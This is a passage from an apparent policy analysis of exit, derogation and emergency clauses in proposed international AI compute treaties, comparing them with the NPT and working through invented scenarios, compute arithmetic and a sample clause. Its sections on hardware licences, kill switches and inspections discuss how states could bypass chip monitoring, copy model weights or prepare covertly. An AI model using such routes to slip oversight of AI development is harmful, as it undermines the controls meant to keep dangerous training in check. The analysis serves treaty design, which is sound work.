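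Ford replies that justified exits would be extremely rare, and that no state that had left or threatened to leave had made a serious case for one. Penalties could then focus on states that had violated the treaty before leaving. But Ford wrote before the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, which gave Iran a better reason to leave than any state he considered had. Under Goldschmidt's narrower rule, an Iranian withdrawal notice could still count as a threat to peace because of the IAEA board's September referral, however strong a reason the bombing gave Iran to leave.

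A stronger reply to the fairness objection is that the Security Council already had power over threats to peace when states joined the NPT, and that Article X requires a withdrawing state to notify the Council. A resolution like Goldschmidt's would use a power the parties knew about. Conditions on future sales do not affect the right to leave. Germany's proposal to deny that right to violators would change the terms the parties agreed to, and would properly need an amendment.

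### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT parties meet every five years to review the treaty. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by eleven governments including Australia, Canada and Sweden, listed discouraging withdrawal among the matters for the 2026 conference. That conference ended on 22 May without an outcome document, as the previous two had, so it produced no agreed text on withdrawal.

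The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes an impasse in which the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. By then, expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme had also been removed from the draft, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). If Iran gives notice of withdrawal, the other parties will have no more of an agreed response than they had when North Korea did so in 2003.

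### Leaving under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft puts a withdrawing state's duties into the treaty from the start, so no party could complain that the others had changed the terms. Article XV requires the state, during the 12-month notice period, to send abroad or permanently disable every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Anything sent abroad must go under control approved by the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China.

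A state that has left can still face "Protective Actions" under Article XII if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These can include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council must come first, except in emergencies. A state that takes such action must publish its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or use the action to force regime change. But any party may decide to act alone, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

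If Arland's missile treaty had a clause like Article XV, Arland would have to scrap its 200 missiles and its missile factories before leaving, and would then have no missiles against Borovia's 500. Under the MIRI draft, a state that feared a rival's secret AI project would likewise do better to stay, because it would keep its chips and could call on the other parties for help. Article XV therefore lets a state leave the organisation but not the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing states forgo the right to AI infrastructure. A treaty meant to work this way should say so openly, because the supreme-interests wording suggests that a state can free itself from the ban, which the next paragraph rules out.

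The case for a clause that still binds a state after it leaves depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. If one country's project could kill everyone, no country's supreme interests could justify building it. A government that doubts the danger will see the clause as a permanent restriction on its power.

Article XV also relies on the withdrawing state's cooperation when it is least likely to cooperate. It does not make exit conditional on giving up the chips, so a state that kept them for the full 12 months would breach the treaty but apparently still leave it. A drafter could provide that the exit takes effect only after inspectors certify that the chips have been removed. The inspectors would need a deadline, or they could hold a compliant state in the treaty by delaying.

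### Whether a major power would sign

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a country leaving with a million of them would give up hardware worth roughly

(1,000,000 ÷ 16) × $500,000 ≈ $31 billion.

This excludes the chipmaking equipment, and the country would also lose the ordinary AI services that ran on the chips. If the United States left, China would be the only other founding member of the council that had to approve where the chips went. American negotiators in 1963 worried that senators would reject a test ban without a right to resume testing, and it would be much harder to persuade senators to accept this duty.

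Each power would gain a strong assurance that the other could not simply leave and race ahead, which might be reason enough to accept the terms. But the assurance rests partly on the threat of force, which is less credible against the United States or China, where bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war, than against a small country, where it is feasible. Smaller states would then have the same complaint that non-aligned countries have about the NPT. A major power would probably sign Article XV only if it was already convinced that it would never want to leave. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

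### Force and the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend self-defence to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a danger that might develop later. The MIRI draft cites Article 51 and claims that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But a training run is not an armed attack, and nobody can reliably predict which run would produce a superintelligence. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

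Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the 2025 strikes on Iran. States do such things, but that does not make them lawful. Iran and some other governments told the 2026 conference that the attacks on Iran's sites had broken international law. For action against a state that has already left a treaty, Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718. The Security Council adopted that resolution under the UN Charter, and it imposed only sanctions, so it is a poor precedent for military strikes by individual states.

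The parties cannot fix this by agreeing, as they do in the draft, that proper Protective Actions are not aggression. Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, which states cannot override by treaty. A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, but a government resisting an air strike has presumably withdrawn its consent, and a state that never joined the treaty has not consented at all.

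A more lawful version would let parties impose sanctions themselves and leave force to the Security Council. If the United States and China agreed, the Council could probably move against a small state much faster than it did against North Korea, though Russia, Britain or France could still veto. It could never authorise force against a permanent member. Drafters who think a secret AI project would move too fast for the Council must accept that their treaty authorises acts the Charter probably forbids. They can point out that threats sometimes work. In the 1990s the United States was preparing to attack North Korea's reactor when talks began that led to a nearly decade-long freeze on its plutonium programme.

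### Hardware locks and chips abroad

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers to exit that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters. Chipmakers could build chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. Or countries could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the treaty. All three would reduce the need for the withdrawing state's cooperation or for air strikes.

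A kill switch would work almost instantly, but a hacker could also use it, or a rival government in a quarrel that had nothing to do with AI. The damage would be permanent. Licences are safer because nobody has to attack anything: the other parties simply stop renewing. The danger is what a state can do between the last renewal and the expiry. With chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, it could perform about this many operations:

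| Time left on the licence | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 days | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |

With a monthly licence, a state with 100,000 chips could exceed the draft's training limit a hundredfold before the chips stopped working. A daily licence would cut that to about three times the limit, but a broken cable or a diplomatic dispute could then shut down a hospital's software by the next morning. Large clusters therefore need much shorter licences than small ones.

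The locks may also fail. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, so for now inspectors must stay on site or the chips must be off. A government that owned the chips could spend years looking for ways to break the locks. Locks on new chips would also leave the chips already in use unlocked. NATO has long relied on a similar arrangement for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Ford describes how the United States keeps them under its own lock and key until it releases them to allies in wartime. But American troops guard those weapons, and the allies are not trying to break in.

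Placing chips abroad needs no new technology, but it needs a host that both sides trust and that can resist pressure from the owner. Such a host would be hard to find for the United States and China. The arrangement also fails if the owner can replace the chips it sent away. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 under its nuclear deal but kept thousands of centrifuges, and it built up a new stockpile after the United States left the deal.

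As under older nuclear safeguards, suppliers could sell chips to importing countries only on condition that inspection continues for the life of the chip, whatever treaties the buyer later leaves. Combined with hosting chips abroad, this looks better than Article XV's requirement that a departing state surrender its chips, because the controls would already be in place when a government gave notice. It would do little to constrain China, which makes its own chips, or the United States, whose companies design most of the world's chips.

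## Drafting crisis clauses for an AI treaty

By late 2026 no treaty limited how much computing power a state could use to train an AI model. Anyone drafting one had to work from one convention about other matters, some voluntary statements and a few model texts by researchers.

### What governments have agreed

The convention is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign. Others followed, including Albania in June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ratification has been much slower. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe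 (2026) announced, and in September Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that nobody else had. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. As of September, the earliest it could enter into force was therefore January 2027.

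The convention would do little in a security crisis. Article 3 lets a party leave out activities that protect its national security interests, as long as they comply with international law. It also excludes national defence altogether, so a government training a military model would not need to derogate or withdraw. Article 35 lets a party leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

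Governments have otherwise relied on voluntary statements. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements need no exit clause because a government can stop following them at any time.

### What researchers have proposed

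The earliest model text, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), bans AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and would enter into force after only two ratifications. The MIRI draft uses the same figure but counts 16-bit operations, while Miotti counts 32-bit ones, so the limits are not quite equal. An undated companion to the MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same rules but a different council. The fourth text, Finke's proposal, would set a much higher limit.

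| Text | Exit | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 6 months' notice, with reasons | Each state prepares and tests plans for halting dangerous AI development |
| Companion to the MIRI draft | 12 months' notice | The agency's head may change limits for 30 days; a council majority may extend the change |
| MIRI draft | 12 months' notice | The same, but the United States and China must both agree to an extension |
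| Finke | 4 months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances | None |

None of the four lets a party suspend its duties in an emergency. Miotti's emergency plans are instead meant to tighten controls, by stopping a training run as it crosses the limit or cutting off access to a dangerous model.

The 30-day power in the MIRI draft is less clear. It applies when "inaction poses a security risk", and the text does not require the change to tighten the limits. If an outsider were about to overtake the parties, the Director-General could argue that keeping a limit was the security risk, and raise the limit for everyone. The United States or China could veto the change, but perhaps not before someone had started training under the higher limit. A drafter should confine this power to lowering limits.

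The closest thing to a derogation is a carve-out in Article IV of the MIRI draft. The treaty's technical body may authorise training above 10²⁴ operations for activities its Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or safety evaluations. Either the United States or China can block a carve-out. In the companion text, a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so no single state can block it.

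Article II of the MIRI draft presumes that any training run that exceeds the limit without permission is an attempt to build superintelligence, and the draft allows sabotage or military strikes to prevent that. A government that exceeded the limit to train a model to defend its hospitals against a cyberattack could therefore face an air strike from its treaty partners.

### A fixed term, with or without an exit clause

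Finke proposes a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit, taking account of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties agreed to study the problem before they agreed on cuts. Unlike that convention, his agreement would impose a limit from the first day.

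This suits a subject on which experts do not yet agree what to ask for. But Finke admits that developers who expect a fixed term to lapse will spend its last years preparing, and that lobbyists will gather around the renewal date. The limit also loosens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken

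10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶

operations at the start. A two-year extension would raise the figure to about 2 × 10²⁷. The MIRI draft tries to slow this by restricting research, whereas Finke's agreement limits only computation and expects AI to keep improving. His version would need a yearly review of the limit, as in Miotti's draft, or a limit that falls on a schedule unless the parties vote to stop it.

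Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial exits from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties. The naval treaty is an odd precedent because it let parties leave, although not before the end of 1936. It better supports barring withdrawal for a long initial period than barring it permanently.

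Without the clause, the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. An outsider's progress probably would not count as a fundamental change of circumstances under those rules, because the parties must not have foreseen the change. Finke, who thinks it might count, has already described such a change before the treaty exists.

Negotiators also cannot be sure that a state with few chips today will have few in year four. A compromise would be an exit clause that no party could use until the technical body reported that an outsider had enough chips to reach the training limit within, say, a year. That would address Finke's concern about needless exits, but a party that feared cheating by another member would need a separate ground for leaving.

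### Which duties a party could suspend

A drafter can sort the duties in the MIRI draft by asking whether a party that suspended a duty could undo its conduct after the emergency, and whether the other parties could still see what it was doing. If either answer is no, the duty belongs in the protected core that no party may suspend.

| Duty in the MIRI draft | Can a party undo the conduct? | Can the others still see? | Result |
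|---|---|---|---|
| Not building superintelligence | No | Perhaps, but too late | Protected core |
| Admitting inspectors and monitoring chips | No, since nobody can reconstruct the missing weeks | No | Protected core |
| Keeping clusters above 16 H100-equivalents at declared sites | Only if every chip comes back | No | Protected core, with supervised emergency moves |
| Not doing prohibited research | No | Only partly | Protected core |
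| Not sending AI chips to outsiders without permission | Rarely | Only until delivery | Protected core |
| Waiting for approval to train between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Yes, with control of the weights | Yes, if the party still reports the run | May be suspended |
| Staying below 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ when modifying an older model | Only with strict control of the weights | Yes, if inspectors stay | May be suspended, up to a ceiling |

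The parties should change the limits, the definition of a large cluster and the list of approved training techniques only by joint decision. A derogation lets one party exceed a limit temporarily without changing the other parties' duties. If Arland could set its own threshold for a large cluster at 1,000 chips, hundreds of its clusters might drop out of the inspectors' records.

Research is in the core because a party cannot unlearn a discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind current language models cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. If an emergency project made a similar discovery, its staff would still know it after the emergency ended.

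Inspections also need better protection than the MIRI draft gives them. The draft requires both the United States and China to agree to a challenge inspection of a suspected site, so either can block an inspection on its own territory. In the companion text, a simple majority of the council can approve a challenge inspection.

### The model that remains after the emergency

Training runs are the hardest case for the test of reversibility. The run ends, but the party still has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An invented model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Over a 25-gigabit connection, somebody could copy it in

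800 ÷ 3.125 = 256 seconds,

or a little over four minutes. No inspector can prove afterwards that a government has deleted every copy.

The party must therefore prepare for disposal before training begins, by arranging to train the model inside a monitored site with a restricted connection and to keep the weights there. The MIRI draft already lets the technical body limit the speed of a site's connections, and it forbids inspectors from taking data away. A derogation clause would have to extend that ban to the party's own staff. It would also have to cover smaller models trained on the large model's answers, because these can retain some of its abilities.

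Even imperfect disposal would help. In the earlier invented example, a false emergency brought an immediate gain of 40 and a lasting advantage worth another 200, so any burden large enough to deter cheats would exceed the 190 that honest states would accept. If disposal removed 80 per cent of the lasting advantage, the total gain would fall to 80, and any burden above 70 would be enough. Negotiators could then deter cheats with a burden that honest states would accept, provided the temporary model did no irreversible harm while it existed.

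### A sample clause

The following derogation clause is invented for illustration. It adapts the conditions in Article 4 of the ICCPR to a treaty with ten parties and the limits in the MIRI draft.

1. A party may exceed the training limits if one of two events threatens its population or essential services: an AI-assisted attack that is under way, or preparations by a state or group outside the treaty for a training run above the limit.
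2. At least 72 hours before training, the party notifies all parties and the technical body. The notice describes the event, the evidence, the site, the chips, the code, the planned number of operations, the purpose and the end date.
3. The party decides whether it needs to exceed the limits. The technical body decides whether the event exists. If it reports within the 72 hours that there is no such event, the party may not train.
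4. The party may carry out one run at one declared site, using at most 10,000 H100-equivalents. The run may not exceed 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 5 × 10²³ if it modifies an existing model. The party must first show that existing models and the treaty's ordinary permissions are not enough.
5. No emergency permits a party to build superintelligence, obstruct inspection, hide chips, send them to outsiders without permission, do prohibited research or train a model to do AI research.
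6. Inspectors from the technical body and from two parties outside the dispute stay at the site. They test the model after each tenth of the run and may stop it if they find dangerous abilities. The weights do not leave the site.
7. The derogation ends after 60 days. The other parties may renew it twice, for 60 days each time, on new evidence. The first renewal needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the second needs three-quarters. The party may not derogate over the same event again for a year.
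8. Within seven days of the end, inspectors seal the weights, all intermediate copies and any model trained on the answers. The party deletes them under supervision within 90 days, unless all parties agree to keep them.
9. While a party obeys this article, no other party may treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence or start a matching run. A party facing the same event may ask to use the model at its site.

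The ceiling of 5 × 10²⁴ operations is close to Scher and colleagues' estimate for gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. It is somewhat reassuring that developers had therefore already trained at that scale. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size two years later would achieve as much as a run nine times larger does now, so the parties would have to lower the ceiling regularly.

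The chip limit gives inspectors time to act. At 40 per cent of maximum speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 15 days to complete the full run, while 100,000 would take 35 hours. If the party then ignored the ceiling, it would reach 10²⁶ operations almost ten months after starting with 10,000 chips, but within a month with 100,000.

### An outsider approaches the limit

Suppose Borovia, which has not joined the treaty, has bought 20,000 H100-equivalents and started constructing a building to house them. Finke designed his exit clause for a case close to this one. Arland wants to train a larger model before Borovia does.

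The clause would probably not let Arland begin its one permitted run in the first weeks. Even the fastest construction Finke found took about four months, so Arland would have time to ask for a carve-out or a joint change to the limits. The parties could also put pressure on Borovia's chip suppliers. If these steps failed and the building neared completion, Arland could show the inspectors its satellite pictures and begin the run.

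That run would not keep Arland ahead for long. Borovia's chips could pass the ordinary limit in about a day and a half, and the emergency ceiling in just over a week. Arland would have to stop at the ceiling while Borovia carried on.

A larger model might not make Arland safer. If Arland fears that Borovia will lose control of a dangerous AI system, building a second one adds to the danger. If it fears that Borovia's army will gain an advantage, one supervised training run is not enough. Arland might learn what models of that size can do and prepare some defences, but the benefit would be modest. If an outsider like Borovia has plenty of chips, the parties would have to raise the limit together, stop it by other means or accept that some of them will leave.

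### A cyberattack on a party

Suppose an AI-assisted attack is shutting down hospitals and power stations across Arland. The government wants a model that can find and repair flaws in its software before the attackers use them.

Arland should start with models it already has. The MIRI draft stops further large training runs but lets parties keep using old models, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Arland could also ask inspectors to approve further training of one of these, up to 10²³ operations. If that were not enough, it could derogate. The notice and a run of 5 × 10²³ operations would together take about four and a half days. Training a model from scratch up to the ceiling would take nearly 18 days, which is too slow to help in a short attack but could be useful in a long campaign.

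The clause works best here because the repaired software is useful on its own, separate from the dangerous model that produced it. Arland can send the software to its hospitals while the model's weights stay at the site, and the repairs remain after it deletes the model. Inspectors need only confirm that the attack is real and serious, so Arland does not have to prove who attacked it.

The threshold has to be high, though. Finke reports that the AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. That is about four malicious incidents a week, so a clause that any of them could trigger would be in constant use.

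Arland's defensive model would also be useful for attack, because a program that finds flaws in Arland's power stations can find them in other countries' too. Inspectors could check each repair before it left the site, but this would slow the defence. The inspectors would also see Arland's weaknesses, so Arland would want to choose which countries sent inspectors. The hardest moment would probably come after 180 days, when the treaty would require Arland's ministers to delete their best defence even if the attackers were still active. The other parties could agree to keep the model under seal for the next attack, but any one of them could block this.

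### War between two parties

The clause is weakest in a war between Arland and Corvania, both parties to the treaty. War by itself is not a listed event, so neither may derogate just to build better weapons. But an AI-assisted attack by either side would let the other derogate, and in a modern war such an attack might come on the first day. Each could then train one model under inspection.

Inspection would be the first difficulty. Inspectors from uninvolved parties could replace those from the enemy, as in the missile treaty, but they would be working at sites likely to be attacked. The MIRI draft requires every party to register the location of its large clusters and update the list every 90 days. If Corvania obtained the list, it would know where to bomb. The draft allows emergency chip transfers with later verification, which would help Arland protect its chips but also give it an excuse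 to hide some.

The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips when the technical body cannot verify what the chips are doing. This rule is sensible in peacetime, but in a war neither army would switch off its chips while it suspected the other was still training, so both would probably break the protected core.

A war between the United States and China would also paralyse the treaty for everyone else. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from both countries must be physically present and give written approval for every training run above 10²² operations, wherever it takes place. Both governments must also approve any challenge inspection and any extension of an emergency change to the limits beyond 30 days. The technical body must share all its information with both governments, so each would have detailed information on where the other's chips are. The 15-member council in the companion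 text could keep working by majority vote, though its five permanent seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who might be on opposite sides of the war.

A drafter can reduce the damage that a war between two parties would do to the treaty by naming substitute inspectors in advance and letting the remaining parties take over the votes of the two at war. The treaty should also say that its core duties apply "in all circumstances", so that a government cannot claim that war suspended them. These provisions would not restrain a government that thought it was losing the war.

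### How the clause could erode

Governments could also wear the treaty down in peacetime. Each safeguard against this makes the treaty slower, harsher or harder to join.

| Route to erosion | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| False emergencies | The technical body must confirm the event | The party has to reveal intelligence, and a real emergency waits 72 hours |
| Endless renewal | A maximum of 180 days and a larger vote each time | A justified derogation may end while the danger continues |
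| Preparation during notice of withdrawal | From the day of notice, large clusters may only run existing models | A state that gives notice in order to bargain loses months of research |
| Copycat exits | A meeting within 30 days, and a common exit date for those that follow | Several parties can leave together more easily |

A government could also create its own emergency. Finke warns that anyone who wanted to keep AI restrictions in place might stage harmful incidents to show that relaxing them was unsafe. A government that wanted a larger model could likewise hire hackers to attack its own power stations to justify relaxing them. The technical body would correctly confirm that an attack was under way. The clause should therefore not depend on the trigger alone, since the inspectors and the disposal rule would still limit what the government gained.

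A withdrawing state could do a lot of preparation during the notice period. The MIRI draft allows training runs of up to 10²² operations without approval. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can finish a run of that size in about 42 minutes, so it could complete some 12,000 of them in a year. The state could use these runs to test data and settings for the large run it planned to start on the day it left. The draft's research limits would forbid much of this, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary work. The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem by making the state give up its large clusters during the notice period. In a treaty like Miotti's or Finke's, which has no such rule, the freeze in the table matters much more.

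A strict freeze might also lead a government to prepare in secret instead of giving notice. A softer version could let the state continue approved civilian training, such as work on medical models, under closer inspection.

### Whether one exception could be fatal

Scher and colleagues would have good reason to reject the sample clause. They argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors who test the model after each tenth of a run might miss a dangerous ability, or the model might gain one between tests. The clause would also confine large runs to emergencies, when governments are frightened and in a hurry.

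Small risks also add up over repeated emergency runs. If each run had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, ten independent runs would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of causing at least one.

The best reply is that without the clause, a government that cannot suspend a limit may leave the treaty or cheat, and then train with no ceiling and no inspectors. Suppose, to take invented figures, that an exit carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and an emergency run carries 1 per cent. The clause would then lower the total risk if more than one derogation in ten replaced an exit. It would raise the risk if governments used it almost entirely for runs they would otherwise have done without. Anyone deciding whether to include the clause therefore needs to estimate how often a derogation would prevent an exit.

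Drafters who think a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations might itself produce superintelligence should leave out the power to exceed 10²⁴. A narrower clause could let a party in an emergency start runs below that limit without waiting for approval, and modify existing models somewhat more than the treaty normally allows. This clause would still give Arland most of what it needed in the cyberattack. It would not help Arland against Borovia, but the broader clause did not help much there either.

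### Whether a great power would sign without a free exit

Great powers have usually kept the option of leaving arms treaties, and an AI treaty would require them to give up more than most of those treaties did. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about other subjects, and therefore to want a plausible way to leave. He adds that governments will be more likely to violate a treaty that restricts them too much. In his scenario, the main penalty for a violation is a loss of reputation.

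The UN Charter is an important counterexample, because it has no exit clause and the great powers joined anyway. The five permanent members of the Security Council received vetoes, so the Council could not order them to do anything they opposed. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a similar power, since nobody can amend the treaty or keep a tighter limit in place for more than 30 days unless both agree.

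But a veto protects a state only from new burdens. If the existing limit became dangerous for the United States, China could refuse to relax it, and vice versa. The sample clause partly fills this gap by giving either country 60 days of relief that its rival cannot veto, which might make a demanding exit clause easier to accept. The sample clause would not satisfy a government that wanted to keep the option of racing to superintelligence, but any clause that did would defeat the treaty's purpose.

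Governments could postpone some of these drafting problems by starting with a smaller treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A first treaty that only required states to declare their large chip clusters and admit inspectors could let them withdraw on fairly short notice, because it would not yet restrict training. The parties could negotiate a training limit and the right to suspend it later, once they had seen how each of them treated inspectors in a dispute.
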